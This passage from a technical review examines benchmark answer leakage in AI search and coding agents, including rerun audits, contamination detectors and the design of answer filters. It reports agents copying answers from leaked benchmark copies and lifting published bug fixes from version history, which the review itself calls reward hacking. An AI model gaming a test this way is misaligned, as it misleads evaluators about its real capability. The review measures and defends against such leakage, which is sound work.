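| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 71.2% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 63.6% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 59.8% |
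| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 66.5% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 69.4% |

The formula comes within 0.2 points of the reported drop for every model. That is closer than would be expected from two separate runs, because a few answers to the unaffected questions would normally change by chance. Perhaps Pang and colleagues reran only the leaked questions and kept the other results. If so, the agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence about the size of the effect.

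Answers leaked to Agents-A1 and XYZ-Aquila-mini at fairly similar rates, but the leaks raised Agents-A1's score twice as much, because that model did much worse without them. Without the leaks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 26 points on the affected questions but barely half a point overall, because so few questions were affected.

Some of these numbers rest on very few questions. If the audit used all 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, as the percentages suggest, the leaked group for Apodex-mini was 42 questions, with 34 answered correctly before the block and 32 after. Two runs under the same conditions could easily differ by that much. For Agents-A1, the group was 142 questions and the number answered correctly fell from 130 to 66, which is very hard to explain by chance.

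The correction also changes the order of the models. Glasseeker-9B, which Pang and colleagues built, scored 61.6% with the safeguards on. Agents-A1 was 1.8 points ahead of it before the correction and 3.3 points behind afterwards. Pang and colleagues had an interest in that result, though they have released their code and data so that others can check it.

### Why leaked and unleaked questions don't compare

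Most audits don't rerun anything. They sort the questions from one run into leaked and unleaked, then compare accuracy on the two groups. That measures A_leak − B, which breaks down into two parts:

A_leak − B = (A_leak − A_clean) + (A_clean − B)

The first part is the effect of the leak. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two groups, measured by how well the same system does on each without leaked answers. There is no reason to expect this difference to be zero. An agent may search longer on questions it finds hard, which makes it more likely to come across a copy of the benchmark. But an old or well-known question may both have more copies online and be easier for the model.

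Comparing leaked questions with the rest can understate or overstate the effect of a leak, and the Glasseek figures include both errors, even though they come from one audit of one kind of system. Without the leak, Agents-A1 got 46.5% of its leaked questions right and 59.8% of the others, so the leaked ones were harder. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 32 points on the leaked questions, while the rerun gives 45. For Apodex-mini, the leaked questions were easier than the rest by about 13 points. The comparison gives an effect of 17 points, while the rerun gives 5.

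Blocking the leak and running the same questions again removes the difficulty term, because each question serves as its own comparison.

### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues used both methods and got different results on one benchmark. They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions by experts in more than a hundred subjects, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The agents answered each GPQA question four times.

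The contamination check examined only web addresses. It marked a question as contaminated if any retrieved address contained the word "huggingface" and some form of the benchmark's name. By this measure, each agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark on 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, around 1% in SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% in GPQA. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools couldn't read its dataset previews. A leakage rate therefore depends on the search tool as well as the benchmark.

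The owners of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to the official files, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some of these users had also removed the marker text that lets developers recognise test data and exclude it from training. In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an unrestricted copy, and gave that one instead.

In the simple comparison, accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was higher on contaminated questions than on the others, by more than 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. On SimpleQA, two of the agents got every contaminated question right, about 7 points above their accuracy on the rest, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions, and if anything slightly lower, which taken at face value means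 that finding the answer key didn't help.

Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. It also fell for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA, so the copies had been helping there after all. The likely explanation is that the GPQA questions whose copies the agent found were harder than average, and the copied answers roughly made up for the difficulty.

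If the 15% means percentage points, the formula gives an inflation of 0.034 × 0.15, or about half a point, on Humanity's Last Exam. That's small compared with the effect of search as a whole, which roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on that benchmark. Han and colleagues argue that small differences decide rankings at the top, where OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points. They put more weight on trust than on the size of the effect.

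The half-point also covers only leakage from Hugging Face pages with recognisable names. In another experiment, the agents could retrieve only pages dated before the benchmark's release. The questions shouldn't need anything newer, yet scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. Copies and discussions of the test on other sites may have raised the unrestricted scores too. But a date filter also removes legitimate recent pages, and Perplexity's filter relies on dates that some pages don't have, so the experiment suggests further leakage but doesn't measure it.

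### Medical questions and the figure of 4%

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* examined the content of the retrieved pages, which Han and colleagues had not done. It ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches are all visible, on 6,803 questions from six medical and biological benchmarks. Text patterns flagged suspicious web addresses, and a program measured the longest stretch of wording that a page shared with the question. A language model read the page to check for explicit answer leakage, the most serious of the paper's three grades of contamination, in which a page gives the exact question together with its answer.

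The paper compared this last detector with human judgement. On part of Medbullets, a set of exam-style patient cases, every case the detector flagged was a real leak (100% precision), and it found 83.3% of the leaks that people had found (its recall). On MedQA, drawn from US medical licensing exams, about 95% of the flagged cases were real, and recall was not measured. The recall figure is uncertain because the detector flagged only ten search steps in all of Medbullets, so the figure is based on at most twelve human-confirmed leaks. If it holds more widely, the true number of leaks is about a fifth higher than the number detected.

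The agent received explicit answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. The share was about 8% on the medical part of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 3% or less on the other four benchmarks. Old exam questions seem to be the most exposed, since revision sites, flashcard collections and forums have been copying them for years.

The paper's headline finding is that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. That figure seems to come from HLE-149, a checked set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions for which its search results contained no suspicious web address. This 4-point difference compares two different groups of questions, which the paper explicitly assumes are equally difficult.

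Its own results make that hard to believe. The same subtraction gives −2.9 points on MedMCQA and −1.5 on MedQA, which would imply that contamination made the agent worse. A better explanation is that the agent tended to reach exam sites when it was struggling.

The formula also limits how much explicit answers can have added to the score on HLE-149. The detector found them for only 3 of the 149 questions, so they added at most 2.0 points, even if the agent would have got all three wrong without them. The rest of the 4 points would have to come from answers the detector missed, milder leaks, or a difference in difficulty.

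On MedMCQA the inflation may be larger than the headline figure. Explicit answers reached 507 of its 2,089 questions, and the agent got 94.9% of those right. A_clean, its accuracy on the same questions with the leaks blocked, is unknown because nobody reran them. If we substitute the agent's accuracy on questions where it encountered suspicious addresses but nothing more serious, 84.4%, the inflation is 2.5 points. If we use its accuracy on the whole benchmark with web search turned off, 72.5%, the inflation is 5.4 points. Neither is a good substitute for a rerun, and the two estimates differ by about a factor of two.

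The paper has better evidence that explicit answers help, because it also tracked the agent's provisional answers during each search. On MedQA, these were right 8% of the time just before an explicit leak and 90% of the time on the next step. On MedMCQA, the figures were 19% and 79%. The before and after figures cover the same questions, so differences in difficulty don't explain the rise. They exaggerate it, however, because the paper counts a step with no provisional answer as wrong, and an agent in the middle of a search often hasn't given one. Some websites also listed the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, which misled the agent until it compared the options themselves.

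A statistical model of these searches supports the same conclusion. It estimates how many times as likely the agent is to reach a correct answer on any given step once a leak has occurred. For explicit answers, this ratio was between 2.2 and 8.9 on the six benchmarks, although the highest value, for HLE-149, had an uncertainty range of 2.5 to 32. For suspicious web addresses alone, the ratio was below 1 on five of the six.

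The paper's results for Google's Gemini Deep Research show that a leakage rate may be a poor guide to how much leaked answers raise a score. In a test of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. It got 99% right with web search and 97% without. Even if leaked answers explain the entire difference, they added only 2 points. A weaker model with the same leakage rate could have gained far more.

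### Retrieving a bug fix that already exists

Coding benchmarks built from old software bugs leak answers on a larger scale. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a 2026 study by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The study's main benchmark was SWE-bench Pro. For each bug in it, as in SWE-bench Verified, the project's maintainers have already published the fix.

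Cursor had one AI agent read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting. The auditing agent saw the problem and the full record of each attempt, but not whether the attempt had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had found the future fix in the project's version history, which came with the test files. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the attempts that passed.

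On a related benchmark, one agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq, using the copy installed on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the agent learned by accident that somebody had already solved the problem. It then went to look for the solution.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with the version history removed and internet access blocked, except for a list of sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8 fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, falling 20.7 points from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has little reason to invent such an unfavorable result about its own product.

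The size of the Opus 4.8 drop is interesting next to the 63%. Attempts that both retrieved the fix and passed made up about 55% of all the tasks (0.63 × 87.1%). Scoring them all as failures would have left Opus with about 32%, when its actual score in the closed environment was 73.0%. If the whole drop came from those tasks, the formula gives

0.141 = 0.55 × (1 − A_clean)

and A_clean is about 74%. In other words, Opus could apparently fix around three quarters of these bugs without looking them up. It copied many fixes that it didn't need to copy, and for that reason an audit that only counts copied answers makes the damage to the score look much worse than it was.

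On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the drops were smaller but still changed the ranking. Among the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Cursor lists, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth with the internet open, at 79.2%, to last in the closed environment, at 71.6%. The listed GPT models lost between 1 and 4 points, while Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting lost 9.

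Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same problem. The company became suspicious when one of its models suddenly improved on SWE-bench Pro and on no other benchmark. The model had been finding the reference solution in the version history. After Poolside closed that route, its staff found other shortcuts, some of which they couldn't remove by repairing the benchmark. In Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the evaluators hide the version history until marking and block GitHub's main web addresses. They warn that the benchmark's official files may still be open to the same exploits.

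### What a rerun can get wrong

Blocking and rerunning is the best of these methods, but the drop it measures isn't always due to leakage alone. Cutting off internet access also prevents legitimate lookups, such as reading documentation, which may account for some of the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost. Jain calls the difference a "proxy" for the effect of closing these leaks. Pang and colleagues' block on GitHub repositories has the same problem, since a repository may be a legitimate source for a research question. Where blocking legitimate sources lowers the score, A_clean is too low and the estimated inflation too high.

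An incomplete block can cause the opposite error, making the estimated inflation too low. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, an agent could still find the same question in a paper or on a blog. Its accuracy in the rerun, A_clean, may therefore be too high because it still includes some copying. Both errors can occur in one rerun, and they don't necessarily cancel.

Cursor's agents tried to look up fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. A drop measured under one prompt may therefore not carry over to another, even with the same model and questions.

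The grading also has to stay the same between the two runs. Liu regraded 800 saved attempts at another airline benchmark with a newer version of its official grader. This changed 77 of the results, some from pass to fail and some from fail to pass, and individual models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points. Most of the leakage effects measured on web benchmarks are no larger than these changes. A team that reran its system months later with an updated grader could attribute a drop of several points to closing a leak when the new grader had caused all of it.

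## How a filter on expected answers is built

An answer filter is a short program that works out the final answer of every entry in the store before the test. For each question, it excludes entries that share the gold answer from the results. These entries are the question's forbidden set. The hard part is deciding when an entry reveals the answer, and researchers have tried methods ranging from comparing two strings to asking a language model.

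### The basic algorithm

The simplest version hides an entry when its final answer equals the gold answer:

```
# Once, before the test
for each entry e in M:
    a = normalise(extract_final_answer(e))
    if a exists: add e to index[a]
    else:        add e to no_answer

# For each test question x with gold answer y
forbidden = index[normalise(y)]
R = empty list
for each entry e in M, from highest sim(q, e) to lowest:
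    if e is in forbidden:
        log(x, e, rank of e, matching rule)
    else:
        add e to R
    if R holds k entries: stop
return R
```

Answers are easy to extract when solutions follow a convention. Many collections of maths problems put the final answer in a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and Singh and colleagues built the forbidden sets for *ThinkRetrieve* by comparing these boxed answers. In other solutions, a program can look for a phrase such as "the answer is". Notes that an agent writes for itself often have no marked answer, so the designer has to decide whether the entries in `no_answer` stay searchable. Keeping them searchable risks a leak, but hiding them could remove most of an agent's memory.

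Normalisation turns different spellings of one answer into the same string. A typical normaliser lower-cases the text, removes units, thousands separators and extra spaces, and rewrites 12.0 as 12. Steps that work well on long passages can ruin short answers. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on a training dataset, looks for shared 13-word sequences after converting the text to NFKC, a standard Unicode form, lower-casing it and dropping common English words. On answers, the same steps would probably delete the band name "The Who", and NFKC turns 2³ into 23.

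The safest choice is for the filter to treat two answers as equal whenever the benchmark's grader does. If the grader accepts 0.5 for 1/2 but the filter treats them as different, an entry ending in 0.5 gets past the filter, and a model that copies it is marked correct.

The loop continues down the ranking until it has k allowed entries, so the model receives the same number of entries with the filter on or off. Otherwise, a lower score might only mean that the model had fewer examples to learn from. The log includes each entry's rank because an entry ranked below the top k would not have reached the model even without the filter.

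### A worked example

Suppose the test question x is:

> A baker has 3 trays with 8 rolls on each tray. She sells half of the rolls. How many rolls are left?

The gold answer y is 12, and the store holds eight entries. The similarities to x are invented, but they fall in roughly the range that Singh and colleagues report for real pairs of maths problems.

| Entry | Content | Final answer | Similarity to x |
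|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exact copy of x, then "3 × 8 = 24, and half of 24 is 12." | 12 | 0.98 |
| B | "Eight bread rolls lie on each of three trays, and the baker sells every second one. What remains?" The solution ends "a dozen". | a dozen | 0.92 |
| C | Copy of x with 5 trays in place of 3, with solution | 20 | 0.96 |
| D | A library has 4 shelves of 6 books and lends out half. How many books remain? | 12 | 0.88 |
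| E | What is the perimeter, in centimetres, of a square with 3 cm sides? | 12 | 0.79 |
| F | "A baker has 3 trays with 8 rolls on each tray. She sells half of the rolls and gives 5 more to a neighbour. How many rolls are left?" The solution goes from 24 to 12 to 7. | 7 | 0.94 |
| G | An agent's note from an earlier run: "Baker with trays of rolls: the grader accepted 12." | None marked | 0.86 |
| H | Advice: "When a problem takes a fraction of a total, find the total first." | None | 0.82 |

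With k = 3 and no filter, the system retrieves A, C and F. The basic filter, whose forbidden set is {A, D, E}, removes A and B moves up, so the model receives C, F and B. D and E ranked fifth and eighth, so removing them doesn't change the result.

The filter has removed the exact copy, but the answer still appears twice in the model's input, in the working of F and as "a dozen" in B. Without the filter, it also appeared twice, in A and F.

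### Matching on the answer

The basic rule compares two final answers:

normalise(final answer of e) = normalise(y)

A broader rule hides e if the normalised answer appears anywhere in its text. In the example, this rule also hides F and G. The program has to match whole words and numbers, or 12 would match 312 and 2012. Even then, a short answer such as 12 appears by chance in many entries.

Dammu's rule deals with this by also requiring the entry to contain enough of the question's wording, f(x, e) ≥ τ. The threshold τ can be fairly low because the entry must also contain the answer. Suppose f is the share of the question's five-word sequences that appear in the entry, and τ is 0.5. The rule then hides A and F but not the library or the square. It misses G because the agent's note doesn't repeat the question's wording.

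### Matching on the question's wording

Other rules ignore the answer and look for copies of the question. Most of them count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. The baker question has 22 words, so it contains 18 different 5-grams and 10 different 13-grams. If G(x) and G(e) are the sets of n-grams in the question and the entry, their Jaccard similarity is

J(x, e) = |G(x) ∩ G(e)| / |G(x) ∪ G(e)|

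or the number of n-grams the two texts share divided by the number that appear in either.

For their question-answering benchmarks, Shao and colleagues removed a retrieved passage if its 13-gram Jaccard similarity to the question was at least 80%. For language modelling, which they scored by how well a model predicted the next 512 tokens of a document, they compared passages with the text to be predicted. They also removed any passage that shared at least 32 consecutive tokens with that text. (Their appendix gives 13 in one place, but the main text and the list of settings both give 32.) RETRO's developers had used only the Jaccard rule, but Shao and colleagues found the consecutive-token rule critical for removing near-identical documents.

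Shao and colleagues then compared this standard filter with no filter and with a much stricter one that removed any passage sharing a run of eight. Language modelling was significantly better with no filter and worsened as the filter became stricter. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore came from overlapping text, but retrieval still helped under the strictest filter. Filtering made little difference on Natural Questions, which they suggest is because the store contained fewer copies of that benchmark.

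Another possible reason is that the rules had little to match. "Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born?" has seven words, too few for an 8-gram, let alone a 13-gram.

Jaccard similarity also works badly when one text is much longer than the other. Entry A contains all ten 13-grams of the baker question, but its solution brings the total to 21, so the similarity is 10/21, or 48%. An 80% rule would keep the entry even though it contains the whole question. If the same question appeared word for word in one of Shao and colleagues' 256-word passages, the similarity would be about 4%.

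Containment avoids this problem by dividing by the question's n-grams alone:

C(x, e) = |G(x) ∩ G(e)| / |G(x)|

Entry A now scores 100%, regardless of how long its solution is. *INFUSER* (2026) used both measures, each with a threshold of 0.8, to check whether its source material overlapped with its starting model's training data.

The effect of a threshold depends heavily on how the program measures overlap. Changing 3 trays to 5 in entry C breaks four of the question's 18 5-grams, so containment falls to 78%. Entry F also shares 14 of the 18. *Optimsyn* (2026) instead measures the share of the text's tokens that fall inside any matching 5-gram. C then scores 82%, and F scores 100% because every word of the question is part of some shared run of five. With a threshold of 80%, a filter that uses containment keeps both entries, while one that uses the token share removes them.

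Very short texts cause the opposite problem, because they can match by accident. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a report on a model for proving theorems, sets minimum lengths for this reason. A problem in ordinary language is removed automatically only if its whole normalised statement matches and contains at least 12 content tokens. Looser matches go to manual review, which is practical when cleaning a dataset once, but not when a system retrieves text thousands of times during a test.

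### Rarity-weighted overlap in Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon

Rare shared wording is much stronger evidence of a match than common wording. "How many are left" appears in countless school problems, while "3 trays with 8 rolls" probably appears in very few. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes a tool called decon that accounts for this. Decon cleans training data, but the same scoring could work on retrieved entries.

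The tool splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage to read. It puts the n-grams from all the questions in an index, then samples n-grams from each training document and looks them up. Most lookups find nothing, which keeps the search cheap. When one does match, the tool extends the match to the left and right, and gives up on a benchmark item after 11 misses. This tolerance lets it find copies with small edits. It then calculates the overlap

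O = Σ idf(g) over n-grams g in both texts / Σ idf(g) over all n-grams g in the benchmark text

where idf, short for inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer n-grams. This is containment with extra weight on unusual wording.

For an item with a question and an answer, the basic score is

S = 0.75 × O_question + 0.25 × O_answer

When an item also has a passage, the tool gives the question a weight of 0.7, the answer 0.2 and the passage 0.1. If the question has fewer than 20 different n-grams, the tool moves some of the question's weight to the other parts. It counts the answer only if it appears near the matching question, which excludes an unrelated "12" elsewhere on a long page. It also lowers the scores of short items unless they match perfectly.

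One of the published formulas seems to contradict its description. According to the text, short matches need to be stronger to be flagged, but the formula multiplies the overlap by 1 for short matches and by 0.8 for long ones, which makes the long ones harder to flag. The multiplier probably belongs on the threshold instead. It is worth checking the code before reimplementing the method.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, used a modified version of decon to clean the training data for six models. For questions it matched 8-token sequences instead of the default 5, and it removed the whole document when the score reached 0.85. Leaving out the rarity weights and length adjustments, the baker entries would score as follows:

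- **A**: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.00
- **F**: 0.75 × 10/15 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75
- **C**: 0.75 × 11/15 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.55

The filter removes only the exact copy. It keeps F, which contains the answer and most of the question, because the extra step breaks up too many of the 8-word sequences.

The team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 on which it reports results. It reports 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, with two datasets still unfinished. MATH-500 has only 500 questions but accounts for 1,619 of the matches, so a retrieval store made from similar data could easily contain several copies of one test problem. About 172,000 matches scored at least 0.95. This doesn't show that paraphrases are rare, because the method finds only close copies, and the team acknowledges that it won't find paraphrased or translated items.

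The program records the file and line of each match and logs every line it removes. An answer filter needs the same kind of record, plus the test question and the entry's rank.

### Embeddings and language-model judges

A rule based on embeddings, the vectors that retrieval already uses, can catch rewording. It hides an entry when

sim(x, e) > τ

Singh and colleagues set the similarity limit τ at 0.90 when they cleaned their bank of solved problems before the test. In one pair they removed, with a similarity of 0.956, both problems showed the same square and heptagon, but one asked for an interior angle and the other for an exterior angle. In another, at 0.953, one problem had a sine graph and the other a cosine graph. They kept a problem about expanding sin³θ because its similarity to the sin⁷x question was 0.898, which is 0.002 below the limit. A slightly different encoder might have led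 them to remove it.

Thresholds also don't carry over from one encoder to another. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), about a cybersecurity model, describes checks for exact matches and shared 8-grams, then an embedding search for candidates with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95, with a language model as a further check. The embedding search leaves out pairs above 0.95 on the grounds that exact matching has already caught them. Singh and colleagues' angle problem is a counterexample, at least with their encoder, because it scores 0.956 without being an exact match. The embedding search would miss it, though the 8-gram check would probably catch it.

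A language-model judge reads the question, the gold answer and the retrieved text, and decides whether the text is a leak. It handles "a dozen" without a special rule, but its decisions depend heavily on its instructions. To flag a leak, the judge in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* has to find the exact gold answer, or the letter of the correct option, paired with the matching question text, as on a flashcard or in a forum post. If it follows those instructions closely, it might keep both B and G.

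*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a broader instruction. It tests agents on questions about past events, such as football results, and tries to show them only what was available before a cut-off date. Its judge blocks any page that states, strongly implies or confirms the answer, and anything with a date after the cut-off.

To test this filter, people labelled 150 calls to the search tool and 150 to the tool that opens web pages, without knowing what the filter had decided. For search results, the filter caught 24 of 26 leaks and blocked four harmless items. For full pages, it caught all 41 leaks but also blocked 14 harmless pages, about a quarter of the pages it blocked. Recall was good, but the samples were small, and a late date often revealed the leak in these questions, a clue that a judge for maths problems would not have.

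### The rules compared

The table shows six rules applied to the baker example. The last row lists the three entries the model would read under each rule. The judge's column shows the result if the judge follows the broad instruction without mistakes, which a real model won't always do.

| Entry | Same final answer | 12 anywhere | 12, plus half the question's 5-grams | 80% of the question's 5-grams | Embedding similarity above 0.90 | Judge: states or implies the answer |
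|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exact copy | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| B: "a dozen" | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| C: new numbers | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| D: library | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| E: square | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| F: 12 in the working | Kept | Removed | Removed | Kept | Removed | Removed |
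| G: earlier note | Kept | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| H: advice | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Model reads | C, F, B | C, B, H | C, B, D | C, F, B | D, G, H | C, D, H |

Every rule removes the exact copy, but all except the judge still let at least one of B, F and G reach the model. This is partly due to gap-filling, because the entries that move up are the next most similar to the question and are often other versions of it.

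Blocking every entry that fails either the "12 anywhere" rule or the embedding rule would remove the first seven entries. This would stop all the leaks but leave the model with only one piece of general advice.

### Before indexing, at query time or after retrieval

A developer can apply a filter before building the search index, during the search, or to the results. Deleting entries before indexing works well for copies of test questions, which should never be retrieved during the test. It works badly for filtering by answer, because the entries that need hiding differ from question to question. The square problem ends in 12, which is a reason to hide it for the baker question but not for a question whose answer is 30. Deleting by answer before indexing would remove every entry that ends in any of the benchmark's gold answers. Singh and colleagues therefore removed near-copies before indexing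 and applied their answer filter separately for each question.

At query time, the program gives the search a list of forbidden entries to skip, as in the pseudocode. This guarantees k results if the store has k allowed entries, but the program has to identify the forbidden entries before it searches. That rules out a language-model judge on a large store, because the judge would have to read every entry for every question.

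Shao and colleagues filtered after retrieval. For each question, they retrieved the top 1,000 passages, removed duplicates and contaminated passages, and gave the model the top three that remained. They estimated that just removing duplicates from their whole store would take 1.5 terabytes of memory and 933 hours of processor time. Checking 1,000 passages takes little memory or time by comparison, and they could change the filtering rule without rebuilding anything.

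They also proved that filtering for contamination after retrieval gives the same result as cleaning the whole store first. The rule judges each passage separately, so removing one doesn't change the order of the others. The three best clean passages in the top 1,000 are therefore the three best clean passages in the store, as long as the top 1,000 contains at least three. For a distinctive answer, 1,000 is more than enough, but if the gold answer is "yes" and the rule removes every passage that contains the word, fewer than three might remain. The program should then fetch more passages instead of giving the model fewer.

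The equivalence also depends on an exact search that compares the query with every passage, as theirs did. Many large systems use faster approximate searches, which may return slightly different results when the store's contents change.

### Search snippets and notes written during the run

On the open web, nobody can work out a forbidden set in advance, so the filter has to check text as it arrives, including the search results themselves. One question in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* asked for the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on January 23, 2026. Without the filter, the agent's first search returned a link to a Yahoo Finance page, and the extract below the link contained the closing value, 53,846.87. The agent answered correctly without opening the page, so a filter that checked only opened pages would have missed the leak.

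A harmless title can also lead to a page that contains the answer, so the system checks both the search extracts and the pages the agent opens. A fast, cheap model reads up to ten extracts at a time, and a stronger one reads up to about 12,000 characters of each opened page. The filter should read at least as much of a page as the agent does, or it could miss an answer near the end.

Restrictions in the search query can't replace this check. *BioStudyBench* (2026), for example, sets a date limit in each query and then checks the date of every returned record, because the dates from the search services had proved unreliable.

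With the Time Machine filter on, five models scored 25 to 37 points lower on the same 61 questions. Some of that drop could come from wrongly blocked pages. The paper also checked filtered scores against scores on live questions, which had no answers yet, and found a correlation of 0.92. This is encouraging, but the 11 data points come from only five systems, three of which appear three times each.

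The agent's notes need checking too, because text that is harmless for one question may give away the answer to another. Suppose an agent working on a question whose answer is 45 opens a page with solutions to several other benchmark questions. The page doesn't contain 45, so a filter that looks for the current answer lets it through. The agent saves a summary that includes "baker with trays of rolls: 12". When the baker question comes up later, its answer is already in the store, in a note the agent wrote after the program built its index.

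The program must therefore process each new note when the agent saves it, and check the note against the current gold answer every time the agent retrieves it. It must also cover files the agent opens without searching, such as the AGENTS.md file where ForgeCode's agent kept its notes.

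## What an unchanged score under the filter shows

An answer filter can also serve as a check on a published result. A team that suspects its system of copying switches the filter on, runs the benchmark again and compares the two scores. If the score holds up, the usual argument runs as follows:

1. If the gains came from copying retrieved answers, hiding the entries that share the gold answer would lower the score.
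2. Hiding them did not lower the score.
3. So the gains did not come from copying.

The argument is valid, so any error must be in its first two statements. The first is false if the system copies from entries that the filter doesn't catch. The second may be wrong if the rerun is too small or too noisy to reveal a drop. Even when both are true, the rerun may provide almost no new evidence, because the filter may have had hardly anything to remove.

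### The ThinkRetrieve rerun

Singh and colleagues use this argument to defend *ThinkRetrieve*. After each search, their system pastes the best-matching solved problem into the model's reasoning and tells the model to check its work again. It repeats this until the model has used a fixed number of tokens. The main comparison system also makes the model keep thinking but gives it no examples.

*ThinkRetrieve* beat that baseline for all five models on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 22.2% to 35.6%. With 30 problems and three runs of each, that is 12 more correct answers out of 90.

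Removing exact copies of test questions and entries above the 0.90 similarity limit cut the store from roughly 600,000 problems to 309,609. A later check of 500 questions from each of two benchmarks found no stored problem above the limit. But the average MATH-500 question still had a match at about 0.87, which raises the question of whether such similar problems sometimes have the same answer.

Singh and colleagues ran the filtered test to check whether answer leakage explained the reported gains. Their forbidden sets ranged from 200 entries to about 6,000, with the largest sets for common answers such as 6, 100 and 120. Accuracy was "essentially unchanged", and if anything marginally higher. They write that this result, together with two other checks, "rules out the answer-leakage explanation for the reported gains".

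### How much evidence is behind "unchanged"

Singh and colleagues give no accuracy figures or margin of error for the rerun. They promise a comparison for each seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), but the appendix on the rerun describes the result only in words.

Some of the missing numbers can be inferred from the paper's other experiments. The rerun used Qwen3-1.7B, a budget of 8,000 tokens, and only the MATH-500 problems at difficulty levels 4 and 5, the hardest. In another experiment with the same model, budget and problems, the baseline got 33% right and *ThinkRetrieve* got 47%, so the gain in question is about 14 points.

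Singh and colleagues also don't report the size of the subset. Five other percentages they give for it are 15, 20, 25, 25 and 30. These are all multiples of 5, as they would be with 20 problems but probably wouldn't be with 100. If there were only 20, each problem would be worth 5 points, the entire gain would be about three problems, and the comparison would be too small to show that the score is unchanged.

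Singh and colleagues also didn't rerun AIME 2025, where the gain was largest, or SciQ, where leakage seems most likely. They acknowledge "substantial paraphrase-level overlap" between the training questions in the SciQ store and the test questions, and they didn't remove it. *ThinkRetrieve* gained between 0.6 and 2.1 points over the baseline on SciQ. Copying on about 2% of the questions would be enough to produce gains of that size.

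The other two checks are the similarity check on the store and an audit of what the search returned. For the audit, Singh and colleagues took runs by a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on the same kind of hard problems and compared the final answer of the first retrieved example with the gold answer. None matched. They don't state how many examples they compared, and they checked only the first one retrieved for each problem, although Qwen3-4B received an average of 5.9 examples per problem with a budget of 8,000 tokens and 14.8 with 22,000.

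Two pairs printed from the audit show how different the answers are. One is the cos⁷θ problem, which the filter would have kept even though its worked solution contains the gold answer.

### The most that a filter can change

Suppose a system answers every question on a benchmark twice, once with the filter off and once with it on. Let q be the share of questions for which the filter changes anything the system retrieves. For all the other questions, the model reads exactly the same text both times. With everything else fixed, including the random choices, it gives the same answers. Only the altered questions can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so

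|S_open − S_filtered| ≤ q

A fall has a slightly tighter limit, because the system can only lose points on altered questions that it got right before. If A is its accuracy on those questions with the filter off, then

S_open − S_filtered ≤ q × A

If a system retrieves several times per question, a question counts towards q when the filter changes even one of its retrievals.

If q is 1%, the score can't fall by more than one point, even when the model copies every answer it sees. An unchanged score is then almost guaranteed, so it can't be used to tell whether the model would copy an answer if it found one.

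The main problem with the defence of *ThinkRetrieve* is that the filtered rerun adds no independent evidence to the audit. If the search almost never returned an entry with the gold answer, as the audit suggests, q is close to zero and the filtered score had to come out about the same. Any reassurance therefore comes from the small q, and depends on how many examples Singh and colleagues audited.

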